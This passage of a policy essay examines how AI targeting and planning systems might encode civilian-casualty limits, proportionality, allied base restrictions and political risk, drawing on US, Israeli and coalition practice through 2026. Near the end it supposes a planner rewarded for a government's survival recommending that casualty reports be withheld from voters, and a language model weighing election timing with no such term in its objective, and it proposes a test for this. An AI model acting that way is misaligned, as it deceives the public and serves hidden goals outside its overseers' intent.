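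Some months later Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance. Gersten says they were meant mainly for use against lawyers and others who questioned commanders' authority. He imagines a general saying, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." In his account, commanders had used the number to decide when to ask for approval, and now used it to stop others from questioning a strike. Gersten is one participant, recalling events two decades later, and he dislikes the NCV because he thinks it ignores the confusion and speed of war. But his account would explain how a rule about authority came to work as a quota.

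During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians, Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. For Afghanistan in 2009, the limit was 1, according to Major R. Scott Adams in the Harvard National Security Journal, and only the defence secretary could approve strikes above it. In the campaign against the Islamic State, the limit for most targets was zero until the end of 2016. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some accounts count deaths and others count casualties, which include the wounded.

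The value also depended on the target. Gersten says that Osama bin Laden would have had an NCV of 30, while a low-level commander typically had zero. When Gersten helped run the campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, he sometimes needed authority for an NCV of 14 or 15, and he telephoned Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command. By Gersten's count, Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100".

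The threshold may still have prevented some attacks. The record of approvals includes only those that commanders were willing to defend to a senior general or the defence secretary, and no list exists of attacks that went unproposed because of the rule. A designer who wants to know whether a referral rule works should log the plans that people dropped before referring them, as well as the decisions on those they referred.

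The Pentagon removed the NCV from its method for estimating collateral damage in 2018. Mike Howard, a spokesman, told Defense Daily that it had not been "either effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, disagreed, saying there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians and that commanders fighting from the air are too far from the people below to do without such a check. Marc Garlasco, who had worked on targeting in 2003 and later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, thought the NCV had served little purpose. A rule based on estimated deaths is only as reliable as the estimates, but nobody compared the predicted deaths with the actual ones, and in 2003 his team had used old census figures.

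The highest values reported in recent years concern Gaza. Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli military sources, that the army had accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior Hamas operative, up to 100 to kill a senior one, and about 300 in one case. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, and that senior commanders had approved some strikes that endangered more than 100. The Israeli military told Abraham that it assesses each target individually and does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said its forces had followed the law. In *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, Lattimer (2023) judged from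 a strike on Jabalia that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times that of the United States in its war on the Islamic State.

An NCV applies to each attack separately, which matters more as software proposes targets faster. Suppose the value is 5 and every attack is expected to cause 4 civilian casualties. Ten attacks a day add up to 40 expected casualties, and a thousand add up to 4,000. Nobody more senior hears about it in either case. A value that officers chose for a slow campaign can therefore allow far more harm in a fast one. A second threshold for the running total would fix this.

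### American policy in 2025 and 2026

Removing the NCV from the estimation method did not stop commanders from setting a numerical limit in a campaign's rules of engagement. No such limit for the war with Iran is publicly known. The publicly known changes concern who may approve an attack and who checks the decision.

On 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2022 policy on strikes against terrorist targets and restored the one from his own first term (White House, *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations*, 2026). Hegseth then signed a directive that eased executive oversight of airstrikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people whom commanders may target, officials told CBS News (*Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*). An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration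 eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said military leaders thought Biden's White House had been too involved in approving strikes, which slowed attacks on fleeting targets. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. Lowering that level has much the same effect as raising an NCV, because either change lets a more junior officer accept a given level of harm without seeking approval.

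Fewer people are now left who might question such decisions. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff to reduce civilian harm, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, as Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The centre also scrapped its database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. A year later the department's inspector general found that it might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House committee that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). In August, Rose and Allam (2026)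 reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration.

It is harder to tell whether the United States now accepts more harm per attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (2026), a former adviser on civilian protection to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the strikes in Iran might reflect intelligence failures or a higher level of accepted risk. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in 2025, against two in 2024 and one in 2023. All 153 died in three strikes in Yemen, which killed 5, 80 and 68 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars put the toll of the Yemen campaign at 258 or more. Because a strike that killed 80 people may have had an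 estimate of 70 deaths, or of 2, these counts don't show how much harm was accepted in advance.

Somebody has to choose how much weight a planning system gives to expected civilian harm, and if the customer doesn't, the supplier's default becomes the policy. An officer who later defends the resulting plan may not know that the supplier chose the weight.

### Why the legal test is a comparison

A casualty limit is one number, while the rule of proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. The rule is in Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the rule.

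Suppose the limit is 10 expected civilian casualties. An attack on a single supply truck in a crowded market might have an estimate of 8, which is under the limit, but most lawyers would probably consider it unlawful because eight casualties is excessive for one truck. An attack on the headquarters directing an invasion could well be lawful even with an estimate of 12. The legal test also covers damage to civilian property. A night attack that wrecks a town's only water-treatment plant while nobody is inside may have a casualty estimate of zero, which passes any limit, but the harm can still be excessive.

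Scaling the limit with the target's rank, as American and reportedly Israeli forces did, brings the number closer to the legal test, but it is still a poor substitute because rank does not measure the advantage of a particular attack at the time it is made. Killing a junior fighter who is about to launch a rocket may bring a larger advantage than killing a senior commander who has lost contact with his units. A table that allows 20 deaths for one rank and 100 for another does not account for this difference.

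The rule applies only to incidental harm from an attack on a military objective, and lawyers share no common understanding of what counts as an "attack", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*. It covers decisions made in the heat of battle as well as planned ones, but Gillard (2018) noted in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that the information reasonably available and the precautions that are feasible vary. An AI system therefore seems able to raise the standard a commander has to meet, because an officer whose software can search years of satellite images in seconds has less excuse for not checking them.

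The proportionality test depends on what the commander expected, so a terrible result does not prove a violation. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in west Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. The investigating officer wrote that the general's proportionality assessment would have been "drastically different" had he known, and that he would have refused to approve the strike. Any system that supports such decisions therefore has to keep the figures for expected harm as they stood when the decision was made. Investigators know how many people died, but they are supposed to use only the information available at the time, as Broude and Levy (2019) set out in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*.

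A limit can also be stricter than the law. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that the zero-casualty limit used against the Islamic State went far beyond what international law requires. He argued that it backfired, because a longer war gave the enemy more time to commit atrocities and because a force that never risks civilians rewards an enemy who hides among them. He offered no figures for either effect. But the harm an enemy inflicts during a delay still matters, and a limit on casualties per attack does not count it.

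### How experts answer when asked for a number

If trained people broadly agreed on how much civilian harm a given target justifies, a designer could ask them and encode the answer. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they agree. The details below come from an earlier, fuller account in Hebrew by three members of the team, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019).

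The 1,483 participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read two wartime scenarios in random order. In one, an army could attack the enemy's main headquarters, and in the other, a relatively small air base. The scenarios ruled out any less deadly way to achieve the same advantage, so that participants would judge only the balance between harm and advantage.

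Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said yes then chose one of four answers: allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, allow it up to a number of civilian deaths that they filled in, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer. The researchers told them to ignore injuries and property damage. To test whether seeing a number beforehand (an anchor) would shift their answers, the researchers first asked some participants whether an attack that would kill 30 civilians was permissible.

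Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while the public divided fairly evenly between zero, any number and a particular number. The academics and officers also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, on average, as the principle implies. The public showed no reliable difference. In the abstract, then, the experts understood the rule. The numbers they filled in were another matter:

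| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of the academics who named a number would accept at most 50 deaths for the headquarters, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. The officers' median for the same target was 50, but a few very large answers raised their mean to 11,448. The table leaves out everyone who answered "none" or "almost any number", so the full range of opinion is wider.

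The researchers then looked for subgroups that agreed more closely. They divided the width of the middle half of the answers by the median and counted a ratio of 1 or less as reliable. No expert group met that standard. For the headquarters, academics from outside the United States came closest, at 1.15, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43. Neither academic discipline nor combat experience made a real difference. American academics and officers gave higher numbers than their foreign counterparts. Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian deaths than American ones, which the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* presented as the most interesting finding.

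Answers also shifted for reasons that should not matter. The anchor of 30 deaths influenced academics and the public, and the order of the scenarios influenced academics. The researchers found no such effects among officers, which is mildly encouraging, though a small effect could go undetected in a sample of 234.

The experiment probably overstates the disagreement about values. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who commented on the Hebrew report, pointed out that participants may also have differed over how much military advantage the attack would bring. Two people who agree that shortening the war by a week justifies 50 deaths will give different numbers if one expects the attack to shorten it by a week and the other by a month. Real planners have intelligence about the likely advantage, and they answer to superiors for their decisions. But forecasts of military advantage are uncertain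 in real wars too, so this source of disagreement would remain.

### The case against encoding the judgement

Those who reject a numerical standard make several arguments. The most basic is that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. People also cannot set a numerical standard until they agree on what to count. At an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), separate sessions dealt with what makes an advantage concrete, direct and military, and with how protecting one's own forces bears on proportionality. The ICRC also holds that the duties in the law of war fall on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. Human Rights Watch has opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because it considers proportionality a matter of human judgement that nobody can program in advance.

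Amichai Cohen, a scholar of international law, describes a view that "excessive" was left vague deliberately. On this view, the word was never meant to yield a number, and the proportionality rule protects civilians mainly through a duty of care. A commander must gather the intelligence a reasonable commander would, plan to minimise the harm, warn civilians unless a warning would defeat the operation, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. Cohen observes that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone for disproportionate attacks, the defendants had failed to take precautions, and no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

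*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by the researchers who ran the experiment, argues that the disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. It suggests reading the rule through virtue ethics, which asks what a commander of good character would do rather than what figure is correct.

*Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), accepts that AI tools can help prevent violations but warns of their effects on human cognition and accountability in targeting. The anchoring result gives some support to the concern about cognition. If merely mentioning 30 deaths changes the answer of a scholar of the laws of war, a recommendation on a screen could influence a legal adviser.

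The experiment supports the claim that there is no agreed number to encode. It equally weakens the case for the usual alternative, which is to rely on trained judgement. If an attack on the headquarters were expected to kill 100 civilians, an officer at the 25th percentile, with a limit of 30, would have to refuse it, while one at the 75th percentile, with a limit of 200, could approve it. Whether those civilians are protected depends on which officer is on duty. Anyone who prefers human judgement therefore needs a reason other than accuracy. Accountability is one, because a court can question an officer about a decision but cannot question a weight in a program.

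The experiment is less of a problem for Cohen's duty of care, which does not depend on a shared number. Gathering information and looking for a less harmful method protect civilians whatever the decision-maker's limit is. But the duty does not help with the hardest decision. After the staff have done everything feasible, an attack may still be likely to kill 40 people, and somebody has to decide whether that is too many.

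### The case for stating the trade

The opposing argument starts from the fact that commanders already make this trade, because each approval or refusal implies something about how much military advantage a casualty outweighs. Suppose a commander approves an attack worth 10 points with an estimate of 5 casualties, which implies a penalty of at most 2 points per casualty. The same commander refuses an attack worth 6 points with an estimate of 4, which implies a penalty of at least 1.5 points. If the commander then approves an attack worth 6 points with an estimate of 6, the implied penalty is at most 1 point, which contradicts the refusal. Perhaps the third attack differed in a way that the points do not capture, or perhaps the commander was tired. Nobody will ask why the decisions conflict unless somebody has written the values down.

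Sarah Holewinski, then head of the Washington office of Human Rights Watch, made a practical version of this case to Defense Daily. Without an NCV or something like it, she said, planners have no "forcing mechanism" to make them discuss which casualties are acceptable. This is consistent with her organisation's opposition to autonomous weapons, because using a number to start a discussion among people is different from using it to replace that discussion.

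Kremnitzer proposed ways to make the comparison less vague. Planners could express the military advantage in lives saved, so that both sides are measured in lives. They could also ask how much harm to their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage. A program can convert the advantage into lives once somebody supplies the inputs, and research on computer models of proportionality attempts this in more detail. But the estimate of lives saved would be far less certain than the casualty estimate, and it would come from people who want the attack to go ahead. Kremnitzer warned that planners tend to exaggerate the advantage.

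Explicit weights would also make visible some influences that are hidden when experts give only a verdict. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge cases of targeted killing. Their judgements varied with the relevant facts, but also with their ideology. A written weight can be ideological too, but critics can see it and propose another.

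The experiment supports part of this case. Academics and officers could put their judgement into numbers, and on average they accepted more civilian deaths when the target became more valuable, roughly as one would expect of people who apply an implicit rate of exchange. But each seems to apply a different rate. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said that the team had hoped experts would help it find the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't".

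A designer who encodes a single coefficient therefore makes decisions consistent by adopting one of many contested views. If the value is too lenient, the system repeats the error in every attack, whereas the errors of many officers would at least partly offset one another. Recording the weight makes decisions reviewable only if someone outside the chain of approval can read it and has the power to object. Armed forces usually classify these values, partly because an enemy who knows the limit can exploit it, and the Pentagon has been cutting the offices best placed to review them. Gersten's story suggests that a written number can also discourage scrutiny, since by his account one served to end a lawyer's questions.

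Among officers who named a number for the headquarters, about three quarters would allow an attack expected to kill 20 civilians, and about three quarters would refuse one expected to kill 300. They were split on an attack expected to kill 100. A program could use this disagreement to mark plans as widely acceptable, widely rejected or contested, and send every contested plan to a more senior person with the reasons for doubt. This would restore the NCV's original function of determining who must approve an attack, with a threshold that rises with the value of the target. To reduce anchoring, the system could ask approvers and legal advisers for their own limits before showing them the program's label.

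The boundaries would need better evidence than one survey with two brief scenarios, and the table omits everyone who would allow no deaths. Someone must also choose whose opinions count. The contested range would be wider and centred higher if it were based only on American officers than if it were based only on Israeli ones. The duty to look for a less harmful method still applies to plans in the widely acceptable group.

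The senior person must still decide what to do with a contested plan. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest refraining from attacks in cases of doubt. They limit this policy to conflicts that involve no existential threat, because restraint can also lead to deaths by leaving a state's own civilians exposed. In an existential war, they say, states should act on their best understanding of proportionality. A program could make restraint its default, but the exception for existential wars depends on a government's view of its own danger, and governments at war have a strong incentive to describe the threat as existential.

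## Measuring alliance strain and risk to a government's survival

Armed forces predict civilian casualties with tables and a formula, but they have no comparable method for predicting an ally's anger or a government's loss of power. When an attack could have political consequences, they rely on rules about who must approve it and lists of targets that commanders may not hit or may hit only under certain restrictions. Designers who want an AI system to account for these consequences can therefore draw on many existing procedures but very few numbers.

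### Sensitive targets, caveats and vetoes

In 2015 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told regional commanders to label a target "sensitive" when the expected civilian harm, political consequences or other serious effects of attacking it exceed thresholds that the rules of engagement normally set. A civilian casualty estimate above the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) made a target sensitive automatically. According to the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, only the president or the defence secretary can approve an attack on a sensitive target.

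A threshold needs a scale, and the instruction provides one for casualties but not for political consequences. A target is also sensitive if a weapon's effects would cross a border, and a program can check this by comparing the radius of those effects with the target's distance from the border. There is no comparable check for whether a strike would embarrass the neighboring country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say their method can accommodate "foreign partner sensitivities" that go beyond the law, but they don't say how to assess them.

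Two lists also reflect political judgements. The no-strike list exists partly to avoid damaging relations with coalition partners and local populations, and its most protected category includes embassies and other countries' non-military property. The restricted target list covers lawful targets that forces may not attack by certain means, sometimes for political reasons. Each of its entries gives the restriction, the command or agency that asked for it, the reason and the person who can approve an attack. These entries are close to machine-readable, and a later reviewer can use the recorded reason to judge whether the restriction still makes sense.

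A national caveat is a restriction that a government places on how a coalition commander may use its forces. According to the Joint Staff slides, the approvals and rules for a strike in Afghanistan depended on the nationality of the aircraft. An optimiser that assigns aircraft to targets would therefore also be choosing which rules apply. If a German jet may not attack a compound and an American one may, the optimiser will send the American jet. The caveat then keeps Germany out of the strike without making anyone in the compound safer, and Germany may still object to what its coalition did.

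A veto goes further because it restricts the whole coalition. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its repression of Albanians in Kosovo. In September of that year, Dana Priest reported in the Washington Post that the American, British and French leaders wanted to personally approve any target likely to cause many casualties or affect large numbers of civilians, such as the power grid and buildings in central Belgrade. Britain also wanted a veto over the targets of B-52 bombers that took off from British soil. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told the Senate afterwards that he would have struck the leadership in Belgrade on the first night. His superior, General Wesley Clark, counted the cohesion of the alliance among his measures of success, and all 19 members stayed to the end. Nobody knows how much sooner the war would have ended without the vetoes,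 or whether the alliance would have survived without them, so we can't use this case to put a numerical weight on an ally's objection.

Vetoes can also fail to stop the most damaging strike. The United States planned its stealth bomber missions in a separate channel that the allies did not control. On 7 May 1999 one of these bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases still listed the embassy at its old address, an error much like the one at Minab.

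### Allied limits on bases and intelligence in 2025 and 2026

In the war with Iran, Britain has allowed its American ally to use its bases only against certain types of target. It at first refused an American request to use them. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* cites British media reports that the government acted on advice from its Attorney General, who feared that Britain could become complicit in an unlawful act. On 1 March, after Iran had struck countries across the Gulf, Starmer (2026) announced in *PM statement on Iran* that the United States could use British bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots or on their launchers. A legal summary published that day by the UK Government (2026) restricts the permission to missile facilities involved in attacks on regional allies.

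On 20 March the government widened the condition to cover missile sites and other capabilities that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). In April the i Paper reported that Britain would refuse the use of its bases for strikes on bridges and power plants, according to TRT World's *UK denies US use of British bases for attacks on Iran infrastructure*. The United States had not yet asked to use them for such strikes, according to Stevens (2026) in *Keir Starmer to ban US using British bases for strikes*. In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, approved American use of the bases, again for strikes that his government classed as defensive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*, which cited Bloomberg. A planning system that still held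 the condition of 1 March would have wrongly excluded the anti-ship sites after 20 March.

It is unclear how Britain enforces the limit. Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the defence minister Al Carns, when asked in Parliament whether London could approve or refuse individual targets, declined to answer on grounds of operational security. Carns also ruled out publishing a list of the strikes. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) questions whether defensive missions can realistically be distinguished from others in a theatre of war. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the Attorney General it was concerned that Britain could be involved in violations of the laws of war through the way individual strikes are carried out, even if the war itself is lawful. An ally that shares this concern would need to know about each strike, so a rule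 about categories of target would not be enough.

Other allies set different limits. Spain refused the use of its bases at Rota and Morón and rejected every flight plan connected with the war, including those for refuelling aircraft, The Aviationist (2026) reported. Spain objected to the war as a whole, so no choice of targets would have satisfied it. Italy turned away American aircraft bound for the Middle East from the Sigonella air base in Sicily because existing agreements did not cover such use, which required parliamentary approval, according to Kington (2026) in *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*. Planners can account for Spain's refusal by removing the bases from a program's inputs, but Italy's depends on a parliamentary vote, which the program can wait for but not predict.

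Allies can also withhold information. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal (Bertrand, 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*). The report relied on unnamed sources, but Downing Street did not deny it (Daily Sabah, *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*). Britain had earlier helped the US Coast Guard find such boats, seize the drugs and detain the crews. Himes and Castro (2025), two members of the House intelligence committee, wrote to the director of national intelligence about reports that Colombia and the Netherlands had also limited their sharing or intended to. France limited its sharing over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Just Security.

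The Caribbean case poses a problem for software that merges intelligence from many sources. Britain was content for its intelligence to lead to arrests but not to missile strikes. When a system combines a British report with satellite images and radar tracks to mark a boat on a map, that restriction is lost unless the designer attaches it to the data and carries it through every later step. If that is too difficult, the ally's only remaining option is to stop sharing intelligence.

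Some effects of an ally's refusal to lend its bases can be measured. TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role* puts Iran's eastern border about 2,300 miles from Diego Garcia, a base in the Indian Ocean, and its western border about 2,500 miles from RAF Fairford in England. The flight from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri is about 6,500 miles, and at that distance each bomber flies fewer missions and needs more aerial refueling. These figures show how much access helps the borrower, but they don't measure the ally's anger or the borrower's own reaction. No formula for choosing targets would have predicted how US leaders responded. OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026) reports that President Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain and said of its bases that "we could just fly in and use it". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported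 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would have to re-examine an alliance that denied it basing rights.

### One objection encoded in three ways

Suppose the hypothetical ally from the opening section, which lends an airfield, sets the British condition that bombers flying from there may attack only missile facilities. The planner has one bomber mission to assign. It can hit a railway bridge from the borrowed airfield, which breaks the condition, hit a missile depot from the same airfield, or hit the bridge from home after a long flight.

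| Plan | Value | With a penalty of 3 | With a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, from the ally's airfield | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Missile depot, from the ally's airfield | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bridge, from home | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The system breaks the ally's condition if the penalty for doing so is 3 points, but chooses the depot if the penalty is 6. One way to set the penalty is to estimate how the ally might respond. If the airfield adds 3 points on average to each of the 200 missions left in the campaign, losing it would mean losing 600 points. The penalty should then be 6 if the breach has a 1 per cent chance of closing the airfield, and 3 if the chance is 0.5 per cent. The decision therefore depends on whether the ally's cabinet is 0.5 or 1 per cent likely to close the airfield, and nobody can estimate that so precisely. The calculation also lets the planner override the ally's consent whenever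 the bridge is valuable enough, which the ally would not have agreed to.

A veto matches what the ally said. It removes the first plan whatever the bridge is worth, so the system picks the depot. But it has two weaknesses. First, if the bridge's value rises by 3 points, the flight from home scores 10 and beats the depot. The system then destroys the bridge without using the airfield, and the ally may be nearly as angry, because its neighbours will not care where the bomber took off. Second, the veto depends on how the target is labelled. If the enemy parks missile launchers under the bridge, somebody must decide whether it now counts as a missile facility, and that should not be the planner, which gains 4 points if the answer is yes.

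With a referral, the system still shows the bridge as its best option but marks it as outside the ally's condition, and offers the depot as the fallback if approval does not arrive in time. It matters who receives the request, because an American general can decide whether to ask the ally but cannot consent on its behalf. Referral within one's own chain of command can also become a formality, as when Lloyd Austin, by Gersten's account, approved every request to exceed the NCV. Referral to the ally is slower, and the ally may not want it, because a government that approves individual targets takes on more responsibility for them. That is a good reason to prefer a rule about categories of target.

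In this case, the veto seems the right default wherever the ally has stated its condition, with referral to the ally when a target's category is in doubt. A penalty is still useful for choosing among permitted plans, for example to prefer whichever of two otherwise equal strikes would embarrass the ally less. An error in the size of the penalty then matters less, because it can no longer lead the system to choose a plan that breaches the ally's condition.

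### Can research supply the number?

The best measurements of political effects come from Iraq and Afghanistan and concern the people who lived near the fighting. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro (2012) combined records of civilian deaths with military records of attacks in Iraq's districts from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in an area rose after coalition forces killed civilians there and fell after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro argue that civilians punish the side that harmed them, either by giving information about insurgents or by withholding it. The study found no rise in attacks after the coalition killed civilians in mixed-sect areas, and no fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

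Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) came closer to estimating a coefficient in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*. They compared Afghan districts where international forces had harmed civilians with districts that had similar past trends in violence but no such harm. A typical incident, with about two civilian casualties, led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They attributed this to revenge, because the effect was local and grew over time. A planner could in principle add three future violent incidents to the penalty for each expected civilian casualty.

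The same paper shows why that would be reckless. The researchers found no similar reaction in Iraq, though Condra and Shapiro, using a different design, later found one in some areas there. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Jason Lyall compared 159 pairs of similar Chechen villages, only one of each pair shelled by Russian artillery. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. A system that counted civilian deaths only by the attacks that follow them would penalize those deaths in Afghanistan, barely penalize them in some Iraqi districts, and reward them in Chechnya. Any term for retaliation must therefore be added to a term for the casualties themselves, not replace it.

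Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in the Pashtun heartland of the Taliban insurgency. Because asking directly about loyalty could be dangerous, interviewers asked about reforms such as direct elections to district councils. They told some respondents that the international force supported the reform, told others that the Taliban did, and did not mention a supporter to a control group. Differences between the groups' answers reveal attitudes towards each side without respondents having to state them. Men who reported harm by the international force supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the international force.

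For an AI planner, this is evidence that killing fewer civilians than the enemy does not cancel the political damage from one's own strikes. The survey doesn't provide a rate per casualty, because it recorded whether people had suffered harm, not how much each additional death reduces support. It also did not measure what anyone did afterwards.

None of these studies measures strain between allied governments, and opinion polls in allied countries are a poor substitute. Sarah Kreps (2010) found that governments kept their troops in Afghanistan despite public opposition because the main political parties agreed on staying. Past refusals are more relevant, but they are few, and governments based them on law, parliamentary procedure and opposition to whole wars. A statistical model fitted to a dozen cases with as many causes will not produce a trustworthy penalty.

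### The adversary's government and one's own

"Regime risk" can refer to two opposite things, and a designer has to say which. The fall of the enemy's government may be the aim of the war. The United States and Israel said they wanted to induce regime change in Iran, according to the House of Commons Library. Starmer said he did "not believe in regime change from the skies". Regime change would therefore count as a gain in one ally's objective and might count as a danger in another's. The prospect of it also affects escalation, since an enemy leader who expects to lose power has less reason to hold back.

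Even after designers decide whether a government's fall counts as a gain or a loss, measuring it is difficult. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei died early in the war, and his son succeeded him. President Trump has since said that regime change has occurred, although he distrusts the new leader. Archigos, political scientists' standard dataset on leaders, records when and how each leader took and left office, so it would register Khamenei's death as an exit but would not show whether the system of government had changed. If an optimiser were rewarded for ending a leader's tenure, such an exit could count as a success even while the same institutions kept firing missiles.

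One of the two main strands of research on one's own side concerns audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. James Fearon proposed the idea in 1994 to explain how threats become credible. Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested it on 1,127 American adults, who read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the president stays out, and in another he threatens to intervene and then does nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) showed that part of such disapproval comes from people who dislike the threat itself, and Marc Trachtenberg (2012) found little sign of audience costs in a dozen historical crises between great powers.

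Leaders can also keep office despite disapproval in surveys, so the second strand measures loss of office directly. Its models estimate a leader's chance of losing office in each period, given that they have lasted so far. *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, 1995) applied such a model to wars between 1816 and 1975. Leaders who took their countries to war risked losing office, and defeat and high costs increased that risk. Long experience in office protected autocrats more than democrats.

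These models describe whole wars, but a planning system chooses between individual strikes. The models can indicate that losing a war endangers a prime minister, but not whether bombing a particular bridge changes that danger. Even if the president's party lost midterm seats because of the war, no method could divide that loss among 13,500 strikes.

### Whether a system should protect a government's hold on power

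The case for counting harm to a government's survival is that wars need political support. A government that loses its majority may have to abandon a campaign halfway, and a coup in a state with nuclear weapons would endanger many people outside the government. Commanders already treat these dangers as strategic risks, and an AI system that ignores them could recommend a plan that succeeds in the short term but loses the war.

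The arguments against weighing risk to a government's survival are stronger when the danger is a lost election. American officers swear to support the Constitution and have no duty to plan for the benefit of the party in power. Voters who punish a government for a damaging war are using one of the few checks they have on it, and software that plans the war to avoid angering them weakens that check. The easiest way to avoid that anger is often to keep voters from finding out what happened. Hegseth's advisers reportedly planned to withhold the Minab report until after the midterms, and a planner rewarded for the government's survival would have a strong incentive to recommend the same.

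Such a term would also distort decisions about when to stop. If a leader loses support by backing down, a system that counts that loss will lean towards carrying out threats. In *War and Punishment*, Hein Goemans (2000) argued that some leaders of partly repressive regimes face exile, prison or death after a small defeat as well as a large one, and so prefer to continue a losing war in the hope of a reversal. An objective that includes the leader's survival gives the system the same reason to continue, and soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences.

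It is reasonable to distinguish the survival of an officeholder from that of the constitutional order. A military AI system should give no weight to whether a government might lose an election. The violent collapse of its own state or an ally's is a harm worth recognising, but such collapses are too rare and too poorly understood to be given a penalty in the objective. The system should instead refer plans that might contribute to one to elected ministers and explain why. Ministers will still consider their own political prospects, but they do so in their own names and can be questioned about it later.

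A language model may take a government's survival into account even if its objective has no term for it. A designer can test for this by changing only the election date in the model's instructions and checking whether the recommended targets or their timing change.

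## Estimating the risk of escalation

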